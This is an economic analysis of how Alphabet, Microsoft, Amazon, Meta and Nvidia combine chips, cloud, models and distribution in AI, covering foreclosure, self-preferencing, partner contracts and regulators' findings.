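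When a company chooses Claude over Gemini, Google's model business loses a customer, but its chip business may sell more and its Anthropic shares may gain value. Alphabet is therefore partly protected if Gemini fails. The arrangement is less comfortable for the Gemini team, because Alphabet is supplying a competitor with chips the team could use. OpenAI, another competitor, has rented TPUs since 2025 and reportedly plans to buy some, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*.

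Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, expects Google to sell outside customers 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems, measured by the electricity they use, for about $84 billion in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* (2026). He expects a gross margin of 30 per cent, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the systems. Google Cloud as a whole kept 36 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter even after paying its running costs. TPU sales therefore probably earn less per dollar of revenue than Google's other cloud business, though the buyer pays for the building and the electricity.

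Google's AI products can also reduce the advertising revenue that funds them. Google still shows fewer advertisements in AI Mode than in ordinary search results, so each person who switches may bring in less money for now. Revenue from Search and related products grew by 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 17 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed the larger-than-expected slowdown in search advertising to greater use of AI Mode. Pichai said, however, that the number of queries was growing faster than at any time in five years. Google expects advertising in AI Mode to catch up and has begun extending it to more countries.

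### Cash, makers and landlords

In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, at minus $5.9 billion. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. In the third quarter it fell to minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet generated $42.3 billion that quarter but spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI infrastructure. That spending was more than twice as much as a year earlier.

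A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine made the third quarter look worse than it was. The $42.3 billion was what remained after that payment, and without the payment the shortfall would have been $3.9 billion. Google was also building up a stock of TPUs to sell, which uses cash before it brings any in.

Spending will keep rising, however. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan. The company has told investors to expect significantly more spending in 2027. It raised $41.1 billion in the third quarter by selling bonds and new shares.

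Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover shortfalls like the latest one for about seven years. An investor quoted by CNA raised the possibility of $300 billion of capital spending in 2027, or $75 billion a quarter. If Alphabet spent that much and its business generated no more cash than in the third quarter, excluding the fine, the reserves would last a little over two years. Revenue is growing too fast for that to be likely, but the estimate shows how much Alphabet now depends on that growth continuing.

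Alphabet's commitments are larger than its reserves. Rijo reported from the quarterly filing that, at the end of September, the company had committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet begun. It had guaranteed another $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which Google may have to pay if a building's tenants cannot.

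Google therefore still depends on suppliers despite its integration, and it increasingly depends on landlords too. Many of these companies now depend on Google as well, since few other customers could replace orders of this size.

### How strong the position is

The strongest case that Alphabet is exceptional starts with the fact that no competitor could cut off Gemini on Google's own phones, while several companies could interrupt ChatGPT. Google also gains when some of its competitors do well, because they rent its computing, buy its chips or have it as a shareholder. It would still have the best distribution if customers came to see all models as much alike, and it would own more computing than any other company if that became the scarcest input. Copying this would take years. Google has been designing TPUs since 2013, while OpenAI only recently began working with Broadcom on its own chips,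 whose rollout runs until 2029.

Sceptics can reply that Google is not the best supplier in most layers. Nvidia sells more AI chips, Amazon and Microsoft have larger cloud businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have often had the models that programmers prefer. Customers can combine the best products of several companies, while Google ties its own products to Gemini even when Gemini is behind. Owning every layer also did not prevent a shortage. Google launched Argon with limited capacity and had to rent data centres from others, and it is now borrowing to expand every layer at once. Its lead in distribution could also shrink if people start asking independent AI agents for what they now look up on Google.

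The sceptics are right that a cloud customer or a programmer choosing a model often has a better option than Google's. But a company that ranks second or third in several layers can still be very hard for outsiders to stop, and unusually few competitors can block Alphabet. The outsiders that still can are mainly TSMC, the memory makers and governments. Until recently investors could not, because Alphabet paid for everything out of its own profits. Its founders still control most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders cannot order the company to spend less. But bond buyers can refuse to lend, and Alphabet has begun to need their money.

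## How owning several layers gives power over others

One harmless reason for a company to own successive layers is to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin, as Google does by using its own chips. Customers can share in the savings. Joseph Spengler explained why in 1950, and economists call the problem he described double marginalisation, because two companies each add a margin to the same product.

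### One margin instead of two

Suppose one company makes the only chip of its kind, and one cloud company buys the chips and sells computing time. A unit costs the chip maker 20 to produce, and the cloud company has no other costs. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold, so customers buy 20 units at a price of 80 and 40 units at a price of 60.

With this demand, a seller earns the most by setting its price halfway between its own cost and 100. If the chip maker charges 60, the cloud company charges 80 and sells 20 units. The chip maker earns 40 on each unit, or 800 in total. No other price would earn it more, and at 50 or 70 it would earn 750. The cloud company earns 20 on each unit, or 400 in total, so the two together earn 1,200.

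If the companies merge, the cost per unit is 20 and the best price is 60. The merged company sells 40 units and earns 40 on each, for a total profit of 1,600. Customers pay less and buy twice as much, and the owners earn more. The separate cloud company had set its price higher than was best for the two companies together because it ignored the 40 that the chip maker lost on every missed sale.

A contract could produce the same result if the chip maker sold at cost and charged a fixed annual fee. The cloud company would then choose a price of 60 on its own, and the fee would divide the 1,600 between them. The case for common ownership is therefore strongest when such contracts are hard to write, as they may be in an industry whose products change every few months.

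*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a model developer and a company that adapts its model for an application. In the paper's numerical example, each unit of use earns the application company 5, of which the developer can take 2.5 as a licence fee. A merger removes the fee, so the application company keeps twice as much. It then puts twice as much work into adapting the model, provided the developer was already sharing everything that helps with that work.

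A drawback of the merger is that it commits the combined company to its own model, even if a competitor later offers one that is easier to adapt. The merger raises the companies' joint profit and benefits users if experience with one model makes later work on it much cheaper, but it can leave both the companies and users worse off if that experience matters little. Letting the merged company use the competitor's model for some tasks reduces the harm. These results come from a simplified economic model with one application and one new competitor, so they show what to look for in a real merger but not whether it is good.

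### Why a monopolist might leave its customers alone

Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago later argued that a monopolist can take its profit only once. Suppose the chip maker is still a monopolist, but many cloud companies compete and resell computing at the price they pay for chips. The chip maker charges 60, the clouds charge the same, and the chip maker earns the full 1,600. It would gain nothing by buying one cloud company and refusing to supply the others, because 1,600 is the most anyone can earn from these customers.

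The chip maker could even lose money by driving an independent cloud out of business. Suppose that cloud improves its service so much that every customer would pay 10 more. The chip maker can then raise its price to 65, sell 45 units and earn 2,025, which is 425 more than it would earn without that cloud. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds a related effect in AI, where a model provider always earns more when the companies that build on its model compete harder on quality. But harder competition on price can reduce the provider's profit, because those companies then spend less on adapting the model, which the provider also charges for.

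The Chicago argument holds only if the monopolist can collect its whole profit in its own layer. If a regulator capped the price of chips at 30 but not the price of computing time, competing clouds would charge 30, customers would buy 70 units, and the chip maker would earn only 700. If it bought a cloud company and stopped selling chips to the others, it could charge customers 60 and earn 1,600. An AI developer that has to sell access to its model cheaply, but earns good margins on its own chatbot, has a similar reason to favour the chatbot.

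The argument also assumes that a customer will not become a competitor. A company with a popular application has the users and revenue to support its own model, so the model developer may want to keep that company small. The argument further assumes that the price of the input captures all the value in the next layer, but the owner of an application may also gain advertising revenue, data and user habits that last for years.

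Finally, a supplier can profit from excluding competitors without being a monopolist. Economists Ordover, Saloner and Salop showed this in 1990, as *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) notes in its review of the research. If a merged company stops supplying its competitors, they have to rely more on the remaining suppliers, which can then raise their prices.

### Ways to favour one's own product

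Foreclosure means refusing or degrading a supply to rivals in order to win in the next layer. Meta owns both WhatsApp and a chatbot, Meta AI. In 2025 it changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses, which kept other companies' AI assistants off the service. It later offered to readmit them for a fee. In June 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Associated Press).

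The fee illustrates a milder method, raising rivals' costs. A competitor can stay on the service but has to charge more or earn less. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, called Meta's fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". Meta replied that the order let OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use for free a product that other businesses pay for, and said it would appeal. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban. Meta did exclude rival assistants, though the order is temporary and the Commission has not finished its investigation.

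A chip shortage can raise rivals' costs even if a cloud company never refuses to supply them. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that newly installed GPUs go first to the company's own Copilot assistants for office work and programming, and then to research. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, get the remainder. Azure's revenue grew by 39 per cent in the quarter she was reporting on, and Hood said the figure would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs installed in the previous half-year. Some Azure customers sell assistants that compete with Copilot, so they were waiting behind a competitor for chips. This is weak evidence of foreclosure, though, because customers with no competing product were waiting too. Hood also said that some of the largest customers had contracts covering their chips' entire useful life, which makes it harder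 for Microsoft to take that capacity back.

A company can use bundling to exclude a better product without denying the product's maker anything. Suppose an employer needs only one AI assistant, and values a rival's at 25 per worker each month and its office-software supplier's at 15. If the supplier sells its assistant separately for 12, the rival can charge up to 22. If the supplier instead includes the assistant in its office package and raises the package's price by 12, the employer still buys the package because it needs the other software. It then already has an assistant worth 15, so it would pay only 10 more for the better one. If the rival spends 12 per worker on computing, it cannot make a profit.

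Default placement works because few people change what is already on their phone or browser. Google paid other companies to make its search engine the default, and an American court found that this helped it maintain an illegal monopoly. AI assistants add a new kind of default because they can choose on the user's behalf. An assistant asked to book a hotel might favour its owner's travel service without showing the user the alternatives. Besanson's analysis suggests that this bias will be strongest where the owner's margins are high, users are inattentive and outsiders cannot easily check how the assistant chooses.

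A supplier can also learn from its rivals' usage. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models to makers of programming tools such as Cursor, Windsurf and Replit, and it sells a competing tool, Claude Code. Its billing records alone would show which of those customers were growing, even if contracts prevented its staff from reading what they sent. Anthropic could use that information to decide which features to build next. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic gives its own tool preferential treatment, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting whether it used customer data this way.

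### A model of degraded service

Besanson, an economist at the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Argentina, has tried to work out when an AI provider would give its rivals worse service. In his economic model, one provider sells access to its AI model and also runs its own application. The provider chooses the quality of service each application gets, including speed, reliability and features. Rival developers then decide whether to enter the market and how much to invest, and users choose among the applications by quality and price.

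The provider gains users for its own application if it serves that application better than the others. But if it treats rivals badly, some of them leave and stop paying for access. Besanson's condition for the provider to favour itself is:

α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | share of an application's quality that depends on the AI service | 0.6 |
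| m | provider's profit margin on each user of its own application | 1.43 |
| s_U | market share of the provider's application | 0.3 |
| s | market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| p | fee that a rival pays for access | 0.2 |
| ρ | probability that a rival enters the market | 0.8 |
| η | percentage change in ρ when q changes by 1 per cent | 0.8 or 1 |
| q | quality of service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1 | 0.7 |

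The left side is the provider's gain in its own application, and the right side is the access revenue it puts at risk. With the example values, the left side is 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.206. If η is 0.8, the right side is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.7, or about 0.183, so the provider favours itself. If η is 1, the right side rises to about 0.229, and favouring itself is no longer profitable. The two sides are equal at an η of about 0.9. The example holds market shares and service quality fixed, but both would change in the full model.

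The bracket contains two gains. The term 1 − s_U comes from improving the provider's own application, and s comes from making a rival's worse. In the example, the improvement accounts for about 0.180 of the 0.206 and the harm to rivals for only 0.026. The condition therefore largely describes a company investing more in its own product, which competition authorities would not normally want to forbid. The smaller gain is still needed to meet the condition here, because 0.180 alone is just below the 0.183 that the provider risks.

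Worse service also discourages rivals from improving their applications, because a rival that loses users earns less from each improvement. The lower investment puts its product further behind than the worse service alone would.

Besanson also describes how a provider may treat everyone equally at first to attract developers, then lower the quality of its service once moving elsewhere has become expensive. Suppose a developer could earn 10 with another provider but would have to spend 4 on moving. The original provider can worsen its service until the developer earns only 6, and the developer will still have no reason to leave.

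Providers can also withhold their best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, to only about twelve partners. The partners would gain an advantage over everyone else, and Besanson's model implies that a provider can profit from such restrictions. But Besanson treats this restriction as a legitimate precaution because the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and because Anthropic published its safety reasons and a plan for wider release.

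### Which companies have the incentive

Besanson applied the model to four companies using figures from spring 2026. The gap in the table is the difference between the quality of service a provider would give itself and the quality it would give its rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Company or business | Gap | Besanson's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.27 | highest incentive |
| OpenAI | 0.20 | elevated, overlapping with Google |
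| Microsoft | not calculated | high capacity, restrained in practice |
| Anthropic, consumer chatbot | about 0.02 | low |
| Anthropic, programming tools | not calculated | elevated, needs monitoring |

Google ranks first because it owns so many of the places where people use AI. OpenAI earns about two-thirds of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, so it has a large application to protect and less revenue to lose from selling access to its models. Anthropic is in the opposite position, with about 80 per cent of its revenue coming from businesses and developers. Microsoft could steer hundreds of millions of office workers towards a favoured model, but by March 2026 it was offering Claude in Copilot alongside OpenAI's models, which Besanson attributes to competition and regulatory scrutiny.

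The numbers are illustrative, as Besanson says. Nobody has measured several of the most important quantities, including η, so he chose values by judgement and set some of them to keep the gaps between 0 and 0.3. The sizes of the gaps are therefore partly assumed. He also models a single provider, although businesses can choose among at least three large ones.

A more serious problem with the calculation is that Google's gap of 0.27 cannot be reproduced by putting Besanson's listed values into his formula, although he writes that readers can rebuild the gaps this way. With his values for Google and 20 rivals, the formula gives less than 0.05, whatever Google's market share. One reason is that the model's demand formula implies a profit margin of at least 1, whereas he enters 0.40 for Google, apparently a percentage margin taken from company accounts. The formula for the gap also omits the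 measures he lists of each company's reach and its customers' switching costs. The ranking is better read as an informed judgement that companies with more users of their own have more to gain from favouring themselves.

Besanson wrote that Microsoft had no foundation model of its own, but that has since changed. On its earnings call for the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft said its Maia 200 chips were running its own MAI models as well as OpenAI's. Having its own models gives Microsoft another product it could favour.

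### Whether customers can leave

One objection is that customers can switch models, so a provider that mistreats them will lose them. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's share of business use of AI models rose from about 12 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent by early 2026, according to estimates that Besanson cites, although Google and Microsoft had far more ways to reach those customers. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8 to 11.5 per cent between July 2025 and January 2026, despite Microsoft's hold on office software. These are estimates by outside firms, whose figures can differ widely, but they suggest that distribution does not guarantee success.

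Besanson's model partly accounts for switching, because η measures how readily rivals leave when service gets worse, including by moving to another provider. Software that sends requests to several models makes leaving easier and so raises η. In the example above, raising η from 0.8 to 1 was enough to remove the incentive to discriminate.

Switching AI providers is harder for some customers than for others. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that model providers bundle their models with developer tools, and that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another. Marciniak (2026) adds in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a customer may have adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products. A customer that switches models may also find that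 the new one runs on the same cloud.

Customers also have to notice that they are being treated badly. A slow answer might come from discrimination by the provider, heavy traffic or a difficult question, and a developer who cannot tell which has little reason to leave. Having a choice of models also does not help a company that has lost access to users. A chatbot maker excluded from WhatsApp can replace its model in an afternoon and still be unable to reach people there.

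The programming tool Cursor has faced a supplier's threat to leave. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which by then included his AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gave a lack of trust as the reason, citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to weaken Cursor, because it sells a competing programming tool, Codex.

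Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models and was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division, according to Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). OpenAI let the November deadline pass, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep supplying the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and to give more of the tool's users access to OpenAI's most advanced models. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

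OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI did not want to lose revenue from a popular tool before going public. If so, the episode fits Besanson's model, in which lost sales restrain a supplier. But the new protections may have resolved OpenAI's original complaint, in which case the threat succeeded.

### The search for hidden degradation

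Meta's ban and OpenAI's threat were public, but there is much less evidence that a provider has secretly degraded its rivals' service. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that the previous version, Opus 4.6, had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos and other new models, but Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. The same complaints could arise if a provider locked in its customers and then lowered quality, if chips were in short supply, or if people gave the model different tasks. Besanson treats the episode as a hypothesis to test. Even if Anthropic did move computing power to a new model, that would not show it was trying to hurt competing applications.

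He proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would send identical requests at the same time through a provider's own application and through the access it sells to developers, then compare speed, errors and features. They would repeat this for months, in several regions and at several price levels, to distinguish temporary shortages from lasting differences. As of April 2026, nobody had published such systematic measurements.

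Even a careful test for discrimination would leave some results open to dispute. A provider's own application usually includes hidden instructions, stored answers and search tools that developers do not receive with the model. Researchers could give both versions the same instructions, but they would still have to decide whether a tool reserved for the provider's own application is a product feature or a form of discrimination.

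## Filling a missing layer by contract or investment

Alphabet has its own business in every layer. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each lack a strong one in at least one layer, and the quickest way to fill the gap is an agreement with a company that already has one. A contract lets a company use another's chips, data centres, model or customers until the contract expires, the parties change it or one of them breaks it. An owner's access does not expire, and the owner can change or withdraw the product without anyone else's consent.

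Contracts also differ in how easily the supplier can cut off access. A model developer can cut off a customer that uses its model through an API more easily than one that runs a licensed copy of the weights in its own data centre. Buying shares in the supplier adds a claim on its profits and sometimes a say in its decisions, but a shareholder with 5 per cent cannot order the company to keep supplying it.

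### Microsoft's own layers

Microsoft is strongest in cloud computing. Azure earned $33.2 billion between July and September 2026, 48 per cent more than a year earlier, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*. Commercial customers had signed contracts for another $677 billion that Microsoft had yet to bill. Like Google's, this backlog depends heavily on one customer. In January 2026, managers acknowledged that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of it, according to the earnings call transcript in Statement Dog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. They said the other 55 per cent came from many industries and regions and was growing by 28 per cent a year.

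In distribution, Microsoft has Windows and the Office programs, now sold mainly as the Microsoft 365 subscription. The cloud version brought in $27.8 billion in the same quarter. Revenue from Windows licences and devices fell by 22 per cent to $3.6 billion, but Windows remains on the computers already in use. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said daily users of the Copilot assistant had grown nearly 50 per cent in three months and more than fivefold in a year. Those growth rates are hard to interpret without the starting number. Microsoft also has no phone operating system, so on a phone Copilot is one more app in Apple's or Google's store.

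Microsoft designs an AI chip, Maia, and a general-purpose processor, Cobalt, for the ordinary computing around AI work. Customers in 14 Azure regions could rent the latest Cobalt by November 2026, and Microsoft planned to reach 23 regions by the end of that year. But Microsoft still makes few AI chips, and it has said it will keep buying them from Nvidia and AMD.

Microsoft's in-house models, called MAI, are a more recent effort. By spring 2026 they were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and Microsoft told investors that it was preparing another to transcribe speech in Copilot and Teams. Shutterstock and the advertising group WPP were among the first outside customers. In June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presented the newer MAI models as competitors to OpenAI's. Generating images and transcripts falls short of the general reasoning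 that Copilot needs, for which Microsoft still uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models are therefore Microsoft's weakest layer, followed closely by chips, and since 2019 it has filled the gap in models through an agreement with OpenAI.

### How the OpenAI agreement loosened

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, in 2019. In return, OpenAI could run its systems only on Azure, and only Microsoft could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The relationship became strained when OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply. The companies changed the terms in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

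| Date | What Microsoft lost | What it kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity | First refusal on that capacity; exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API; use of OpenAI's technology in its own products until 2030 |
| October 2025 | First refusal; rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware; exclusivity for some products and for American national security customers | Stake of about 27%; $250 billion of new Azure orders; rights to models and products until 2032; freedom to develop advanced AI alone |
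| April 2026 | Exclusive licence; exclusive hosting of the API; uncapped share of OpenAI's revenue | Non-exclusive licence until 2032; capped payments until 2030; first release on Azure in most cases; no more payments to OpenAI |

Microsoft had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new computing contract first. Microsoft could keep the business if it had the capacity, but it could no longer make OpenAI wait if it did not. Microsoft gave up this right too in October 2025, but the loss was softened by OpenAI's promise to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services.

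The October terms also changed a clause under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system able to match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI would decide when that had happened, so it had a financial reason to declare it early. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration, and extended Microsoft's rights to cover models developed afterwards. In April 2026 the companies made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", tying them instead to a fixed date, which is much easier to enforce than a disputed definition of AGI.

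The April agreement also changed what Microsoft earns when it sells an OpenAI model on Azure. Microsoft had been paying OpenAI a share of that revenue, and it gave up exclusivity in return for ending those payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). If the share was 20 per cent, the rate the press has reported for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, then Microsoft would have kept $80 of every $100 a customer spent on an OpenAI model, compared with the full $100 on one of its own. Now it keeps $100 either way, before computing costs. Microsoft therefore has less reason to push customers towards its own models, even though its ties to OpenAI are looser.

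Microsoft still profits from OpenAI's growth. Its stake was worth about $135 billion after the October restructuring, and by the end of 2025 it had paid $11.7 billion of its $13 billion funding commitment, according to Game Industry Library (2026). Its percentage stake has since fallen as OpenAI brought in new investors. Ámbito reported that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its revenue, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole previous financial year.

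That sum combines OpenAI's payments for computing with its revenue share, and Microsoft does not publish the split. Documents leaked to TechCrunch put the net revenue share at $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025, so most of the money is probably for computing. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, equal to about two months of that quarter's sales. If OpenAI ran out of cash, Microsoft would lose a large customer as well as part of its investment.

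The arrangement makes Microsoft's finances look very different from Alphabet's. Alphabet pays to train Gemini, while Microsoft records a sale when OpenAI trains a model on Azure. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, nearly as much as Alphabet, but had $18.6 billion of free cash flow while Alphabet's was negative. OpenAI is only one reason, since Microsoft also earns high margins on software. As a shareholder, Microsoft bears part of OpenAI's losses.

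The April terms still applied at the end of November 2026, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investor site Aktiencheck. Microsoft had lost every exclusive right in the original deal but kept the right to use the models.

### Amazon's two laboratories

Amazon has the largest cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. Its weakest layer is its models, called Nova, which it announced in December 2024. Epoch AI has placed Amazon's in-house lab well behind Google's and Meta's.

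Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is in millions of homes, and its shopping site has its own chatbot. But when Amazon rebuilt Alexa around a modern language model, it reportedly used Claude, which is made by Anthropic.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, in nonvoting shares. Its Trainium chips may give it more influence than its shares do. Customers can use Trainium only through AWS, so a developer that writes its software for Trainium would have to change both chip and cloud provider to leave. Anthropic also helps Amazon's engineers design later generations of the chip, which should make them better suited to Claude and harder for Anthropic to replace. Amazon's influence is still far from complete, because Anthropic also buys Google's TPUs.

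In 2026 Amazon also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The Financial Times reported on 31 July that Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment for a stake of roughly 5 per cent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon paid about $10 billion for each percentage point. Microsoft invested $13 billion at less than $0.5 billion a point, because it put in most of the money when OpenAI was far more likely to fail.

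Amazon's shares in two competing laboratories protect it if either falls behind. They also give it a reason to offer both companies' models to its cloud customers, since it can earn something whichever they choose. But neither stake gives Amazon control, and either laboratory could favor another cloud provider.

### What the American regulator found

Much of what outsiders know about these agreements comes from a study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The documents run only to September 2024, and the staff withheld many details to protect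 the companies' secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company did what.

The cloud companies required the AI developers they invested in to spend much of the money on their cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. When Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. If providing that computing costs Amazon 60 cents per dollar of sales, Amazon gets back $1.6 billion in margin and has in effect paid $2.4 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. One cloud company also reasoned that if its partner went bankrupt, it could recover what it had spent on equipment by renting the machines to others or using them itself.

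Some agreements restricted how the developers could sell their models. At least one developer had to offer its models on its partner's cloud on the same terms as through its own API. It could not launch a new model on its own API first, or draw customers away from the cloud by keeping a much better version for itself.

The cloud companies also learned a great deal about their partners. At least one exchanged employees with its partner, and a company in the study called these staff "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company saw its partner's revenue figures every week. Another planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. The partnerships also gave cloud companies early warning of what computing AI developers would need, which helped them plan chips and data centres.

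Switching cloud providers was slow even when a contract allowed it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. OpenAI was much smaller then and had far fewer customers to keep connected during the move.

In a section on areas to watch, the staff also said that cloud companies might favour their partners when computing was scarce, lock them in, or use what they learned to build competing products. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chairman days later, voted to publish the findings but dissented from this section. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), which his colleague Melissa Holyoak joined, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".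 He still thought the agency should stop the largest technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers.

Later events support him in part. The exclusivity that might have locked OpenAI into Azure was gone by April 2026, more because OpenAI needed computing than because of any regulator. But Microsoft has since released models that compete with OpenAI's, as the staff thought a partner might. Microsoft's contract gave it broad rights to OpenAI's technology, and it told investors that it was building on that technology to lower its costs, so the releases do not show that it misused confidential information.

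### Meta, with no cloud to sell

For its models, Meta relies less on partners than Microsoft or Amazon does. It developed the Llama models itself and in April 2026 replaced them with a new family, Muse, starting with Muse Spark, according to Axios. It can offer its models to billions of people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. But those apps run on phones whose operating systems belong to Apple and Google, and Meta has to accept other companies' rules elsewhere too. In October 2026, Nadella said Muse was adopting Microsoft's system for confining AI agents on Windows computers, as were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

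Meta designs some of its own chips but depends on Nvidia for most of its computing. Its weakest layer, though, is cloud. In early 2026 it still had no cloud business, so no outside company depended on its large data centres.

The gap also leaves Meta with less protection if it has built too much computing capacity. A cloud company with spare chips can rent them out, as one company in the FTC study planned to do if its partner failed. Meta would have to use its spare chips in its own products, or set up a rental business when others might also have chips to spare.

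### Nvidia, moving up from chips

Nvidia starts from the opposite end of the chain, with chips. Fortune reported that its revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centres. Almost every developer needs its chips, but it has no large public cloud, and its weakest layer is consumer distribution, where it has no popular product. Several of its largest customers are also designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

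Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, which customers can download and run on its chips. Giving models away can help Nvidia sell chips. If capable models are free, more businesses can afford to run AI on their own machines, and many of them will buy Nvidia's chips to do it. These businesses may also depend less on the few cloud companies that dominate Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has little to gain from a model so good that it drives OpenAI or Anthropic out of business, because both are large users of its chips.

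In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. The Next Web reported the price as $12.93 billion, about twelve days of Nvidia's revenue, and said Nvidia had promised to leave the site open. The purchase would give Nvidia a form of distribution among developers, but not the public.

Owning the site does not give Nvidia ownership of the models on it. Nvidia could not withhold them for long, because their developers could publish the same files elsewhere. It could have more influence through small choices, such as which models the site recommends and which chips its software supports best. If a free model ran well on Nvidia's chips after one click but needed a week of work on Google's or Amazon's, many developers would never try the other chips. A promise to keep the site open does not clearly rule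 this out, and it is easier to change than a contract.

### A partner's model or one's own

Microsoft's experience is the best evidence that a company can gain power with a partner's model. It put OpenAI's models into Office and sold them on Azure while it had little of its own to offer. Training a competing model at the same time would have duplicated most of the expense. An executive at one company in the FTC study argued against "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI for that reason. Another company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. A company that relies on partners can also change them. Microsoft sells Claude alongside OpenAI's models, whereas Google puts Gemini into its products even when customers might prefer something else.

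A strong enough licence can come close to ownership. In November 2023, in the week after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft had the staff, computing and data to do so. The October 2025 terms confirmed that Microsoft's rights covered the design and weights of OpenAI's models. Cursor could only send requests to models that OpenAI ran, so it had no comparable protection when OpenAI gave it eleven weeks' notice.

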